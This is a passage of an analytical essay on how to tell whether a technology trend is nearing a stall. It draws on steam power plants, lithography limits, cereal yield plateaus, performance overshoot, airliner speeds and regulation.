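A steam power station burns fuel to boil water and sends the steam through a turbine. No heat engine can turn more than a certain share of its heat into work, and the share depends only on the two temperatures it works between:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The Mountaineer coal plant in West Virginia heats its steam to more than 500 °C, according to Scientific American. The Carnot limit on efficiency, calculated from temperatures in kelvin, is 61 per cent for steam at 500 °C (773 kelvin) and cooling water at 25 °C (298 kelvin).

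American plants stalled well below the physical limit. *Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992) gives the average fuel consumption of new plants from 1948 to 1986. Converted to efficiency, the figures are 28 per cent for 1948–52, 33 per cent for 1953–57 and 35 per cent for 1963–67, before a fall to 32 per cent by the 1980s. Most of the gain had come by 1957, which fits the AI Impacts series, where the average efficiency of all plants stops rising in 1960.

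An analyst applying the headroom formula in 1965, with the Carnot limit as the ceiling, would have found that efficiency could rise from 35 to 61 per cent, or 0.8 of a doubling. At the average pace since 1950, efficiency would double in about 46 years, so the analyst would have concluded that progress could continue for up to 37 more years, but there was no further progress.

Hotter steam raises the Carnot limit, but boilers and pipes have to survive the heat and pressure. Their metal set a lower limit, which was the one that mattered. Gordon describes the design frontier advancing in small steps as metallurgists developed better steel alloys. Raising the Carnot limit from 61 to 70 per cent would take steam at about 720 °C. Power Magazine notes that nickel-based superalloys allow higher temperatures, so further progress was physically possible, but not with the steels that utilities were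 buying.

Gordon also telephoned the managers of plants with unusually high or low productivity. They supported his view that the trouble began with the equipment makers. Machines had become larger, hotter and higher-pressure for decades, and the new big plants had unexpected maintenance problems that required many more workers. Output per worker in coal-burning plants grew by about 8 per cent a year from 1948 to 1958, but fell by almost 2 per cent a year from 1969 to 1978. Environmental rules contributed, but Gordon ranks them second to the technical barrier.

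*Unleashing Innovation in Electricity Generation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, instead blames the utilities, arguing that regulated monopolies had no incentive to adopt better technology. Weak incentives may well have prolonged the plateau, but they are a poor explanation for when it began, because the same monopolies had been buying more efficient plants for decades.

Some clues preceded this stall, but they gave little warning. Hirsh, who wrote the standard history of the American utilities, argues that long success with a conventional technology left the industry badly prepared for the end of that success. When the technology appeared to stall in the late 1960s, most managers either did not recognise how serious this was or did not want to believe it, and they turned to financial and public-relations problems. Yet the evidence had been accumulating for ten years. Utilities had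 three ways to improve a plant, and they ran out one after another. Steam temperatures had mostly stopped rising by 1957, pressure stopped rising in the late 1960s, and new units stopped getting larger in the mid-1970s. Anyone tracking steam temperature instead of efficiency or cost would have seen the earliest sign.

### The long life of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits using optical lithography, which shines light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted the end of this technique. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) draws on interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to reconstruct how those experts arrived at the limit they predicted.

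They started with the Rayleigh criterion, a sound piece of optics:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k_1$ depends on the lens, the resist and the rest of the process. In 1977 experts took $k_1$ to be 1 and the largest practical $NA$ to be 0.167. With the 436-nanometre light used at the time, this gives features of 2.6 micrometres. They thought the shortest usable wavelength was about 240 nanometres, which put the limit at 1.44 micrometres, less than one halving away. They expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

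The figure of 0.167 looks like a fact about lenses, but it came partly from the customers. A wider lens has a shallower depth of focus,

$$\text{depth of focus} = 0.5\,\frac{\lambda}{NA^2}$$

and chipmakers wanted a depth at least three times the size of the smallest feature, to allow for surfaces that were not perfectly flat or perfectly placed. With $k_1 = 1$, that means $0.5\lambda/NA^2 \geq 3\lambda/NA$. The wavelength cancels, and $NA$ can be at most 0.5/3, or 0.167. Shorter wavelengths then seem to be the only way forward.

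Henderson shows that nearly everything the experts had held fixed went on to change:

- The machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to get those beyond an $NA$ of 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, which could go higher, appeared in 1978.
- Experts regarded lens-making as a mature science. Nikon and Canon then entered the business and made a series of breakthroughs, and $NA$ passed 0.4 within about a decade.
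- Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the feature size instead of three times as large, which tripled the permissible $NA$ to 0.5.
- Better resists and tighter process control brought $k_1$ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

An $NA$ of 0.5 and a $k_1$ of 0.5 together lower the limit from 1.44 to 0.24 micrometres without changing the shortest wavelength.

The belief that optical lithography was near its limit drew investment to alternatives. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but optical machines kept improving, so that by 1994 a replacement had to reach about 0.1 micrometres. Henderson adds that if X-ray lithography had taken over on schedule, historians could have concluded that optical lithography had run out of usable wavelengths, and nobody would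 have known that the limit could be moved. Some stalls that now look physical may have happened because investment moved elsewhere before the technology reached a physical limit.

Experts kept predicting the end of optical lithography too early. When Henderson wrote in 1994, they had moved the limit to 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. Resor recalls a later roadmap that put the end just after 0.13 micrometres. The 2001 roadmap extended optical methods to 0.065 micrometres and listed only successors for the generation after that. According to SemiWiki, optical lithography eventually reached the generation called 14 nanometres, although such names no longer match any single dimension on the chip. Chipmakers did not begin mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, until around 2019. Extreme ultraviolet machines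 are also optical, using mirrors instead of lenses, and they obey the same Rayleigh criterion.

The limit that experts gave in 1977 was 24 times the floor that physics sets at the wavelength they assumed. A single exposure cannot print evenly spaced lines with a $k_1$ below 0.25, and a lens working in air cannot have an $NA$ above 1, so the floor at 240 nanometres is 0.06 micrometres. Chipmakers later got past this floor by using shorter wavelengths, putting water under the lens and exposing the same layer several times. By the headroom formula, a factor of 24 is 4.6 halvings. Features were halving every four to six years, so the error amounted to roughly two to three decades of progress. That is small on a logarithmic scale but very large for a company choosing where to invest a billion dollars.

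### Telling a hard limit from a soft one

All of these limits came with an equation, so an equation is no evidence that a warning is sound. The soundness of a warning depends on what stops each term in its equation from changing. A constant of nature and the cost of refrigeration constrained $kT/q$. The limit on $NA$ depended on claims that lens-making was mature and that customers would not accept a shallower focus, which are opinions about what people will manage to do. An analyst could have noticed that difference in 1977 without knowing about Nikon's future lenses.

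The true stalls also came when the alternatives were running out at about the same time. Around 2001, chip designers were losing the ability to lower voltage, shorten clock cycles and let chips produce more heat, all within a few years. In lithography, by contrast, two of the three terms in the Rayleigh criterion had hardly changed when the experts declared the limit.

Rising costs would have been a misleading sign that chip progress was nearing its end, though people often read them that way. A lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million by the early 1990s, with decades of progress still to come. Chipmakers could spread that price over more and more chips. But heat has to leave each chip through its own surface, so selling more chips did not raise the 130-watt limit.

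Steam plants fit this test least well. Their limit was a property of steel, and metallurgists had raised it many times before, so in 1957 it would have looked as movable as the limit on lenses. The only evidence of a coming stall was that temperatures had levelled off while pressure and size were still climbing. The test was also derived from three cases whose outcomes were already known, which is too few to show how often it would fail on a new one.

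## Have cereal yields reached their ceiling?

Yields of wheat, rice and maize rose steeply in the second half of the twentieth century, then stopped rising in some of the most productive regions. Sunlight sets a physical limit well above present yields, but farms, like steam plants, reach a lower, practical limit first.

Lobell, Cassman and Field (2009), in *Crop Yield Gaps*, define yield potential as the yield of a well-adapted variety when water, nutrients, pests and diseases do not hold it back. Only sunshine and temperature then limit the crop, along with rainfall on fields without irrigation. Farm yield is the average that farmers in a region harvest, and the yield gap is the difference between yield potential and farm yield.

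Researchers have to estimate yield potential because no farm is managed perfectly. They simulate it with crop models, measure it on carefully managed test plots, or take the best harvest among many farms. These estimates can differ widely. For China's early rice crop, Lobell and colleagues list a farm yield of 5.6 tonnes per hectare and a potential of either 7.0 tonnes, from the best farms, or 9.8 tonnes, from test plots. Farmers were therefore reaching 80 per cent of potential by the first estimate and 57 per cent by the second, so a forecaster could have concluded either that yields were near their ceiling or that they were only a little more than halfway to it.

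### From sunlight to grain

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, break yield potential down into a light budget:

$$Y = 0.487 \, S_t \, \varepsilon_i \, \varepsilon_c \, \varepsilon_p$$

Here $S_t$ is the solar energy that reaches the ground over the growing season, and 0.487 is the share of it at wavelengths plants can use. The crop's leaves intercept a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of this usable light and convert a fraction $\varepsilon_c$ of what they intercept into biomass. A fraction $\varepsilon_p$ of the biomass energy ends up in the harvested part.

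Their worked example is a soybean field in Illinois (soybean is not a cereal, but they report similar results for maize, wheat and rice). Each square metre received 620 megajoules of usable light. The crop intercepted 89 per cent of it, converted 3.2 per cent of that into biomass and put 60 per cent of the biomass energy into seed:

$$620 \times 0.89 \times 0.032 \times 0.60 = 10.6 \text{ megajoules per square metre}$$

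Soybeans contain about 23 megajoules per kilogram, so this is 0.46 kilograms per square metre, or 4.6 tonnes per hectare.

For fifty years, breeders raised yield potential mostly by increasing light interception and the harvested share. They developed plants with larger leaves that covered the ground sooner, and shorter stems that left more of the plant's energy for grain. Neither factor can rise much further. Perfect interception would add only 12 per cent to the soybean yield, and no crop can achieve it because the ground is partly bare for weeks after sowing. The harvested share cannot get close to 100 per cent because a plant needs stems, leaves and roots, and cannot turn their cell walls back into seed.

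Conversion, by contrast, has room to improve. Its theoretical maximum is 9.4 per cent of usable light for crops such as wheat, rice and soybean, and 12.3 per cent for maize. The Illinois soybeans reached about a third of their maximum, so their conversion could in theory rise nearly threefold, or by one and a half doublings. Much of the loss occurs in bright light. A leaf uses more than 80 per cent of the photons it absorbs in dim light, but less than 10 per cent in full sun.

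Breeders had been reluctant to work on photosynthesis, partly because crops with faster photosynthesis did not generally yield more. But when researchers in the Illinois field raised the carbon dioxide around the plants from 380 to 550 parts per million, leaf photosynthesis rose by 23 per cent and seed yield by 15 per cent. Zhu and colleagues think that better leaf arrangement and engineered enzymes, among other changes, could more than double yield potential. Sceptics cited by Lobell and colleagues reply that natural selection has probably optimised photosynthesis already. The low conversion rate, like the limit on lithography lenses, may or may not be fixed.

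### Why farms stop at about four-fifths

Farm yields tend to level off before they reach their potential. Lobell and colleagues found several major rice and wheat systems at 70 to 80 per cent of potential yield, and concluded that none had exceeded 80 per cent. Once farms reach that level, their yields can grow only about as fast as the potential yield does.

The main reason is that farmers try to maximise profit, not yield. In trials on farms in six Asian countries in the 1970s, more intensive management, mostly extra fertiliser and insect control, raised rice yields by 25 to 30 per cent. At the prices of the time, the extra grain rarely paid for the extra inputs.

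Uncertain weather makes closing the last part of the yield gap even less attractive. If an input costs 100 dollars per hectare and has an even chance of returning 200 dollars or nothing, the expected return equals the cost, so a farmer gains nothing on average by buying it. A seasonal forecast that raised the chance of success to 80 per cent would increase the expected return to 160 dollars, and more farmers would buy the input.

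Farmers also can't know the best sowing date in advance. In the Yaqui Valley, a wheat district in north-west Mexico, it was 15 December in one year, 28 November in another and 23 December in a third. This uncertainty accounted for roughly a quarter of the difference between average and maximum yields. The highest-yielding fields also changed from year to year, which suggests that luck mattered more than skill or soil.

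So the four-fifths mark is an economic pattern, and Lobell and colleagues expect that better information could move it. The evidence for it is also imprecise. Their table includes two Indian states with wheat yields at 89 and 95 per cent of potential, and they suspect measurement error in the extreme values. They may well be right, but if every higher reading is treated as an error, no data could contradict the limit.

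### Counting the plateaus

The first detailed global map of stalled yields appeared in 2012. It used about 2.5 million census observations, covering 1961 to 2008, from some 13,500 political units. The researchers fitted a constant, a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic to each unit's yields, and classified the trend by whichever fitted best. Yields had stagnated on 37 per cent of the world's wheat area, 35 per cent of its rice area and 26 per cent of its maize area, and were still rising on most of the rest.

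Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013) object in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends* that a cubic has no biological justification and that some of the regions highlighted on the map grow hardly any of the crop. A cubic or quadratic curve also cannot stay level, so it can only represent a plateau as part of a bend.

The results also depend heavily on the data. For China, the 2012 map shows yields stagnating on 79 per cent of the rice area and at least half of the wheat area. *Patterns of Cereal Yield Growth across China from 1980 to 2010*, which sorts trends into similar categories, finds stagnation on about 50 per cent of the rice area and 16 per cent of the wheat area.

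Grassini and colleagues examined yields for 36 combinations of crop and country or region, mostly from 1965 to 2010. They fitted six models to each, including a straight line, a line that changes slope once, a line that ends in a plateau, and exponential growth. Yields ended in a plateau in 14 cases, including rice in China, South Korea and California, and wheat in India, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. These cases accounted for 33 per cent of the world's rice production and 27 per cent of its wheat production. Since the sample covered 56 per cent of world wheat production, yields had stopped rising for nearly half of the wheat they examined.

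They suggest that farms in the high-yield regions were nearing their biological ceiling. That ceiling cannot explain all fourteen cases, because one is maize in East Africa, where yields are very low and farmers lack inputs, capital and roads.

They also report that no crop resumed its earlier growth after a plateau. This is weaker evidence that plateaus are permanent than it sounds, because in their model a plateau lasts until the data end. A yield that flattened for ten years and then recovered would probably have fitted another model better. Some plateaus were also recent. The one in French maize had only seven years of data, and the 2012 map shows French maize yields still rising on about 90 per cent of the area.

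By one estimate, confirming a plateau takes 4 to 18 years of flat yields, depending on how much yields vary with the weather. About eight years are enough in the steadiest regions. Even then, later harvests can change the conclusion. *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops*, a study of German variety trials and farms, found a statistically significant plateau in farm yields of winter wheat from 1999. When the researchers added the 2013 and 2014 harvests, the plateau model no longer fitted significantly better than a straight line. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so the plateau may not have been real, or two good harvests may have hidden it.

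### French wheat and the dispute over causes

French winter wheat is a better-established case. *Yield trends, variability and stagnation analysis of major crops in France* covers harvests up to 2016 and classes yields as probably stagnant since 1997 on 66 per cent of the winter wheat area. If breeders had run out of improvements, new varieties should have stopped outyielding old ones around then.

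They did not. *A study of genetic progress due to selection reveals a negative effect* uses two long series of French trials, which began in the 1970s and ran to 2010. The raw yields flattened just as farm yields had. After the researchers corrected for the effect of each year, which varieties grown in the same season share, yields rose steadily throughout, by up to 0.137 tonnes per hectare a year under intensive management. A later analysis of forty years of trials, *Wheat priority breeding traits for Europe*, puts the gain from breeding at 0.054 tonnes a year, stable since the early 1980s. Over twenty years, even the lower figure adds up to more than a tonne per hectare that did not appear in farm yields. (If old varieties lose their resistance to disease as they age, such comparisons overstate what breeding achieved.)

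Brisson and colleagues (2010), in *Why are wheat yields stagnating in Europe?*, combined French yield statistics and trials with crop models driven by weather records to find what had cancelled the gain. They concluded that from 1990 the changing climate had partly offset genetic progress, through drought while the stems were growing and heat while the grain was filling. They could not rule out that changes in farming had also contributed from 2000. Farmers were growing oilseed rape in place of legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, and to a lesser extent were using less nitrogen fertiliser.

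The biological and climatic explanations can both be partly right. Yield potential depends by definition on temperature and rainfall, so a worse climate lowers the ceiling while better varieties raise it. French farms could have been close to a ceiling that stayed level because the two effects cancelled out. If breeding can no longer raise yields, they will stay flat whatever the weather does, whereas in France, where warming may have offset the gains from breeding, a pause in warming should let yields rise again and a pause in breeding would probably make them fall.

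Gerber, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk*, tracked farm yields and their ceiling separately for ten crops from 1975 to 2010. They defined the ceiling as the "attainable yield", the level exceeded on only 5 per cent of the harvested area with a given climate, soil and level of irrigation. It therefore reflects the best current practice and lies below yield potential. This ceiling rose significantly on 78 per cent of the world's wheat area between 1975 and 1985, but on only 4 per cent between 2000 and 2010. Between the same two periods, the share fell from 94 to 65 per cent for rice and rose from 88 to 97 per cent for maize.

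Gerber and colleagues think the difference is probably due to heavier investment in maize. If so, the apparent biological ceiling in wheat is partly the result of a shortage of research money. They also describe places where the ceiling rose but farm yields stalled. They suggest environmental rules in western Europe as one cause, since farmers there may deliberately use less fertiliser and fewer pesticides. On a chart of average yields, these cases would look the same as a biological limit.

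### Straight lines and compound forecasts

Many yield forecasts would have failed even without a plateau, because they assumed compound growth. Grassini and colleagues found that straight lines, with or without a break, described all 36 of their cases adequately. A yield that rises by the same number of kilograms per hectare every year grows by a smaller percentage each year.

Whether rice yields in India stalled depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or in kilograms. The average yield was about 1,500 kilograms per hectare in 1970 and grew by 45 kilograms a year, or roughly 2.9 per cent. By 2010 it had reached 3,300 kilograms and was still growing by 45 kilograms a year, but the percentage rate had fallen every year, to 1.3 per cent. A forecaster who had compounded the 1970 rate for forty years would have predicted about 4,700 kilograms, which is over 40 per cent too high, even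 though the annual gain in kilograms had not changed.

This mistake appears on a large scale in published projections. In one, Californian rice yields rise by 1.4 per cent a year from 2010 to 2050, reaching about 15 tonnes per hectare, although they had stayed near 9 tonnes since 1990. A widely publicised goal of 20 tonnes per hectare for American maize by 2030 required yields to rise by 506 kilograms a year, more than four times the rate since 1965.

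For American maize, an exponential fitted slightly better than a straight line, but Grassini and colleagues chose the line partly because exponentials had done badly elsewhere. They warn against extending past trends into the future, since much of the growth came from changes farmers can make only once, such as adopting short-stemmed varieties and starting to use fertiliser.

Yields can grow linearly, without stalling, and still fall short of what people need. In *Yield Trends Are Insufficient to Double Global Crop Production by 2050*, Ray, Mueller and colleagues (2013) estimated that yields were growing at non-compounding rates of 0.9 per cent a year for wheat and 1.6 per cent for maize. Doubling production by 2050 would have required 2.4 per cent a year.

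### A closing gap as a warning

Anyone could calculate from the light budget that there was little room left to increase light interception or the harvested share, which gave some warning of trouble but not of when it would come. Warnings based on recent yields alone have a poor record. Lobell and colleagues, who were themselves worried about stagnation, recall that many earlier projections from short-term trends soon proved far too pessimistic.

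Gerber and colleagues tested a more specific sign of stagnation, a narrowing gap between farm yields and the attainable yield. They identified places where the gap had narrowed between 1986 and 2000, then checked whether yields there stagnated from 2000 to 2012. For nine of the ten crops, stagnation was more likely in these places than elsewhere, by factors from 1.78 for sugar cane to 3.75 for soybean. The narrowing predicted stagnation more reliably than the local yield series or the size of the gap did. The result was similar when they compared only the fastest-growing places, so the tendency of fast growth to slow down does not fully explain it.

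Even when flagged places have a higher risk of stalling, many of the warnings can be false alarms. If 20 per cent of other places stalled and the risk was twice as high in flagged places, 40 per cent of those would stall and 60 per cent of the warnings would be wrong. Relying on the sign also means assuming that new varieties or more investment will not make the ceiling rise faster.

It does, however, produce dated forecasts. If the trends of roughly 2000 to 2010 continued, areas producing 51 per cent of Bangladesh's rice and 34 per cent of Vietnam's would close their yield gaps by 2030.

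## When do buyers stop paying for further improvement?

Manufacturers may stop improving a product when further gains are no longer profitable. Performance overshoot, which is improvement beyond what most buyers can use or will pay for, can therefore stall a trend that engineers know how to continue.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made the idea famous in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, which drew mainly on the disk drive industry of the 1970s and 1980s. Leading drive makers kept adding capacity for their most demanding customers. Newcomers sold smaller drives that held too little for those customers but suited smaller computers. The small drives improved, and once they held enough for the established market, buyers there could choose by size, convenience or price instead of capacity. The leading firms often lost their position at that point, so Christensen called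 such products disruptive.

Someone who knew both what a product offers and what buyers need could put a date on overshoot. If a product offers $S$ and a typical buyer needs $N$, and these grow at logarithmic rates $g_S$ and $g_N$ per year, the product catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln(N/S)}{g_S - g_N}$$

years. Suppose a product offers a quarter of what buyers need and improves by 40 per cent a year. If needs grow by 20 per cent a year, it will be good enough in nine years. If needs grow by 30 per cent, it will take almost nineteen, and if they grow by 40 per cent, it will never happen. The product's own progress is easy to look up. The growth of needs is much harder to measure, and the date depends heavily on it.

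### Satisfied buyers and rival firms

Adner and Levinthal (2001), in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, turned the idea into a model. Each buyer has a minimum performance $F_0$ and rejects anything below it at any price. For a product with performance $F$ at or above that minimum, the most the buyer will pay is

$$P = P_0\,(F - F_0 + 1)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $P_0$ is what a barely adequate product is worth to that buyer. They set $\alpha$ at 0.2, which makes the exponent one quarter. A buyer with a $P_0$ of 3 will pay 3.57 for a product one step above the minimum. The fifteenth step raises the price this buyer will accept only from 5.90 to 6.00. Each step adds 0.2 to the cost of production, so from the sixth step onwards the improvement is worth less to this buyer than it costs.

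They simulated two competing firms and a hundred such buyers, who had different budgets and minimum performance requirements. In each period a firm could improve its product, cut its production cost, do some of both, or do nothing. In a representative run, the firms first improved the product and its price rose. From period 12 they concentrated on cutting costs, to reach buyers who found the product good enough but too expensive. From period 33 the price was roughly stable, but performance kept rising steadily.

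In Adner and Levinthal's model, performance kept rising because satisfied buyers still chose the better of two products at the same price. Neither firm could charge much for an improvement, but each expected it to win customers. When Adner and Levinthal ran the model with only one firm, all innovation ended in period 50.

Satisfied buyers are therefore not enough to stall a trend. Competition between firms can sustain it as long as further improvement is cheap. Improvement is always cheap in the model because the technology can improve without limit and firms can offset the cost of each improvement with savings elsewhere. Competition should help much less where a better product costs much more to make or run.

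Personal computers in the 1990s resembled the model's last phase. Computing power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996, while the average machine still cost about 2,000 dollars. The price of a given amount of computing power therefore fell by at least 29 per cent a year. The stable price does not prove that buyers had all the power they wanted, because new software such as Windows 95 needed faster machines and some people may have had to buy more power just to keep up. The price gap between fast and slow computers sold in the same year would be better evidence, because it shows what buyers would pay for speed alone.

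In 1997, computers for less than 1,000 dollars suddenly appeared. Adner and Levinthal attribute their arrival to the internet, which needed less performance than earlier uses and attracted buyers who cared more about price. Adner modelled this kind of competition in a 2002 paper, using rival technologies and different groups of buyers. In the model, a cheap newcomer can win over the established technology's customers while it still performs worse, provided it meets their minimum requirements and they place little value on the extra performance.

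### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The first successful jet airliners, in the late 1950s, cruised at roughly 900 km/h, much faster than the propeller aircraft they replaced. Most airliners still fly at about that speed. Passengers care about hours more than kilometres per hour, and the time for a distance $D$ at speed $v$ is $D/v$. A small increase $\Delta v$ saves about

$$\frac{D\,\Delta v}{v^2}$$

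so the benefit of each extra km/h shrinks with the square of the speed. The table shows what this means for a 5,500 km flight, about the distance from London to New York, ignoring the time needed to climb and descend.

| Starting speed | Flight time | Saved by flying 100 km/h faster | Saved by doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km/h | 11 h 00 min | 110 min | 330 min |
| 900 km/h | 6 h 07 min | 37 min | 183 min |
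| 1,900 km/h | 2 h 54 min | 9 min | 87 min |

Even if aircraft speed had kept doubling on schedule, each doubling would have saved half as much time as the last. Time on the ground makes the saving a smaller share of the whole journey. If a flight takes six hours at 900 km/h, and getting to, through and from the airports takes another four, doubling the speed shortens the journey by only 30 per cent.

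Flying faster also becomes more expensive, because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising altitude. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. In the model's terms, each step was worth less and cost more than the last, and rivalry between manufacturers was not enough to offset this.

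Many people in the 1960s, including Boeing's planners, expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, so Boeing designed its 747 to be convertible to carry freight. This shift required enough passengers to pay for the hours saved, fuel to remain affordable, and governments to tolerate sonic booms over land. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, before Concorde had carried a paying passenger.

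Sonic booms from military aircraft shattered windows and broke dishes in the 1960s, as Novak (2026) recalls in *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights*. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency restricted speed instead. Concorde, in service from 1976 to 2003, flew mainly over the Atlantic.

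That 2026 document proposes replacing the speed limit with a noise limit. An aircraft could fly supersonically over land if the boom's pressure at the ground was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, or about 5 pascals. The FAA aims to finalise this rule and a second rule on noise by mid-2027.

The ban explains only part of the stall. Speeds had levelled off more than a decade before it, although some of that delay was the time needed to develop a supersonic airliner. The ban also did not cover the open ocean, yet no manufacturer built a successor to Concorde, which flew ocean routes for 27 years. But losing the overland routes left manufacturers with fewer aircraft over which to spread their development costs. If the new rule takes effect, orders for quiet supersonic aircraft will help show how much the ban mattered. A lack of orders would point to fuel costs and the shrinking value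 of the time saved as causes.

### Checking 77 cases

Overshoot is easy to claim for almost any mature product. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Christensen and Michael Raynor wrote that improvement "almost always" outruns what customers in a given part of the market can use. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), King and Baatartogtokh tested this on the 77 cases in Christensen and Raynor's book and its predecessor. They surveyed and interviewed about 80 experts, most of them academics, about four elements of the theory, and did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation.

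| Element | Cases in which experts found it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 |
| The improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 of 77 |
| Established firms were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 of 77 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 of 77 |

Only seven cases had all four elements, among them Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. If the elements were unrelated, we would expect four or five such cases by chance, so seven is weak evidence that they tend to occur together.

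Overshoot was by far the rarest element, even though Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves to illustrate their theory. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, points out that this selection should have favoured them. Overshoot is also hard to define in some fields. A doctor whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed about surgery asked whether overshoot would mean "too little risk of death".

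The count of 17 depends on a strict reading. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls the study's view of the theory very literal. King says the experts judged whether products had exceeded what mainstream customers wanted. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald's *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015) makes the weaker claim that established firms exceed the needs of some customers and ignore others. It also describes disruption that needs no overshoot, because it starts with people who could not buy the product before. For example, small personal copiers were sold to school librarians and others who had been making do with carbon paper.

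These refinements make the theory more plausible as an account of how newcomers succeed, but less useful for predicting stalls. Nearly every product exceeds the needs of some customers, so finding a few such customers is little help in predicting whether the product's main trend metric will keep rising. The survey examined industries in which newcomers had threatened established firms, so it cannot show how often overshoot stalls technologies in general. Its experts also looked back after the outcome was known, so it cannot show whether anyone could have measured overshoot beforehand.

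The historian Jill Lepore had attacked the theory a year earlier in *The Disruption Machine* (2014), which reexamined the original case histories and found that they did not fit it. Slate (2014) gives one of her examples, the drive maker Seagate, which Christensen had presented as a typical victim although it remained a leading firm. In a passage that Longreads reprinted, she also called the theory's reasoning circular, because in it an established company that fails must have failed to disrupt, and one that succeeds has merely not failed yet. Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa (2013), in *Is Technological Trajectory Disruptive?*, criticized the disk drive data, finding that the shape and vertical axis of Christensen's well-known performance graph varied between publications.

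Christensen, Raynor and McDonald reply that many people misunderstand the theory and that critics often raise problems it has already addressed. They say studies of many industries, from retail to heart surgery, have validated its key elements. King disagrees, citing several quantitative studies that could not confirm it. Part of the reply also does not answer Lepore's objection. Christensen and his coauthors write that the failure of many internet retailers on disruptive paths is not evidence against the theory, since the theory predicts little about who will win in a new market. That limit is fair, but it means that successes in new markets should not count as evidence for the theory either.

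### When needs catch up

The theory has done better at explaining past cases than at forecasting. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned in the 1990s that firms ignoring 1.8-inch disk drives would lose out to newcomers. A marketing executive at a drive maker publicly disagreed, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. The larger 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch formats came to dominate, and makers stopped producing 1.8-inch drives. Christensen and Raynor also predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but it remained a specialised tool because the rival techniques improved so much.

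Buyers' needs often grow as performance improves, which undermines many claims of overshoot. King and Baatartogtokh's experts cited office computer networks, whose speed rose rapidly while customers found uses for the extra bandwidth. In 1984 Apple used a powerful processor in its first Macintosh to run a graphical interface, so spare computing power made the machine easier for beginners. Adner and Levinthal's model holds each buyer's minimum requirement constant, but they acknowledge that the palm-sized video camera raised expectations so far that the ten-pound shoulder models of the early 1990s became obsolete.

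In the catch-up formula, new uses like these raise $g_N$, which postpones overshoot, or raise $N$ itself, which can reverse it suddenly. A forecast of overshoot can therefore fail because of a use that nobody foresaw. Such forecasts are probably safer where extra performance has few conceivable uses. A faster airliner can only save time on a journey of fixed length, whereas a faster processor can run programs that nobody has written yet.

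### What could be measured beforehand

The most direct sign of satisfied buyers is a falling price premium for the best product. In Adner and Levinthal's model, though, the value of each further improvement starts to shrink as soon as a product passes the buyer's minimum, well before improvement stops being worthwhile. An analyst therefore has to compare the premium with the cost of the next improvement. If a laptop that is 20 per cent faster costs 60 dollars more to make, and its premium over the slower model has fallen from 200 dollars to 70, its maker has little reason to go further. Competition can also push the premium down while buyers still value the speed, so a low premium is stronger evidence that buyers are satisfied when few of them choose the faster model even at a small extra charge.

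Longer replacement cycles are another sign. If 120 million people each replace a device every three years, manufacturers sell 40 million a year. If they wait four years, sales fall to 30 million a year, which leaves less money for development and slows progress along the experience curve. But people also keep devices longer when the devices are more durable or when money is short. They may also wait because a technical limit has left the new model hardly better than the old one. In that case, the longer cycle is a result of the stall and comes too late to warn of it.

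Advertising is easier to follow than either, and probably less reliable. A company that stops promoting speed and starts promoting battery life may be doing so because customers have enough speed or because its engineers can't deliver more. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor wrote that processors already offered "much more speed than mainstream customers can use", as King and Baatartogtokh report. Clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards because the chips had become too hot to run any faster, and chipmakers began promoting other features. An analyst who relied on the advertisements could easily have concluded that buyers had lost interest in faster clocks.

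## When do regulation and safety requirements slow a trend?

Rules can stop a trend that engineers could continue and buyers would pay for. The American ban on supersonic flight over land did this by outlawing a use in which extra speed would have been valuable. Other rules slow a trend more gradually. A regulator can take longer to approve each product or demand extra equipment, such as a backup cooling system. It can change its requirements during construction, forcing builders to tear out finished work. It can also expect a new product to do better than those already on sale, which makes approval harder as the old products improve.

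A single rule usually shifts a trend without changing its slope. If approval takes two years, buyers get everything two years late, but products still improve at the old rate. The rate falls only while the delay is growing. If a technology improves at a rate $\mu$ and the delay lengthens by $\delta$ years each year, buyers see improvement at the rate

$$\mu(1-\delta)$$

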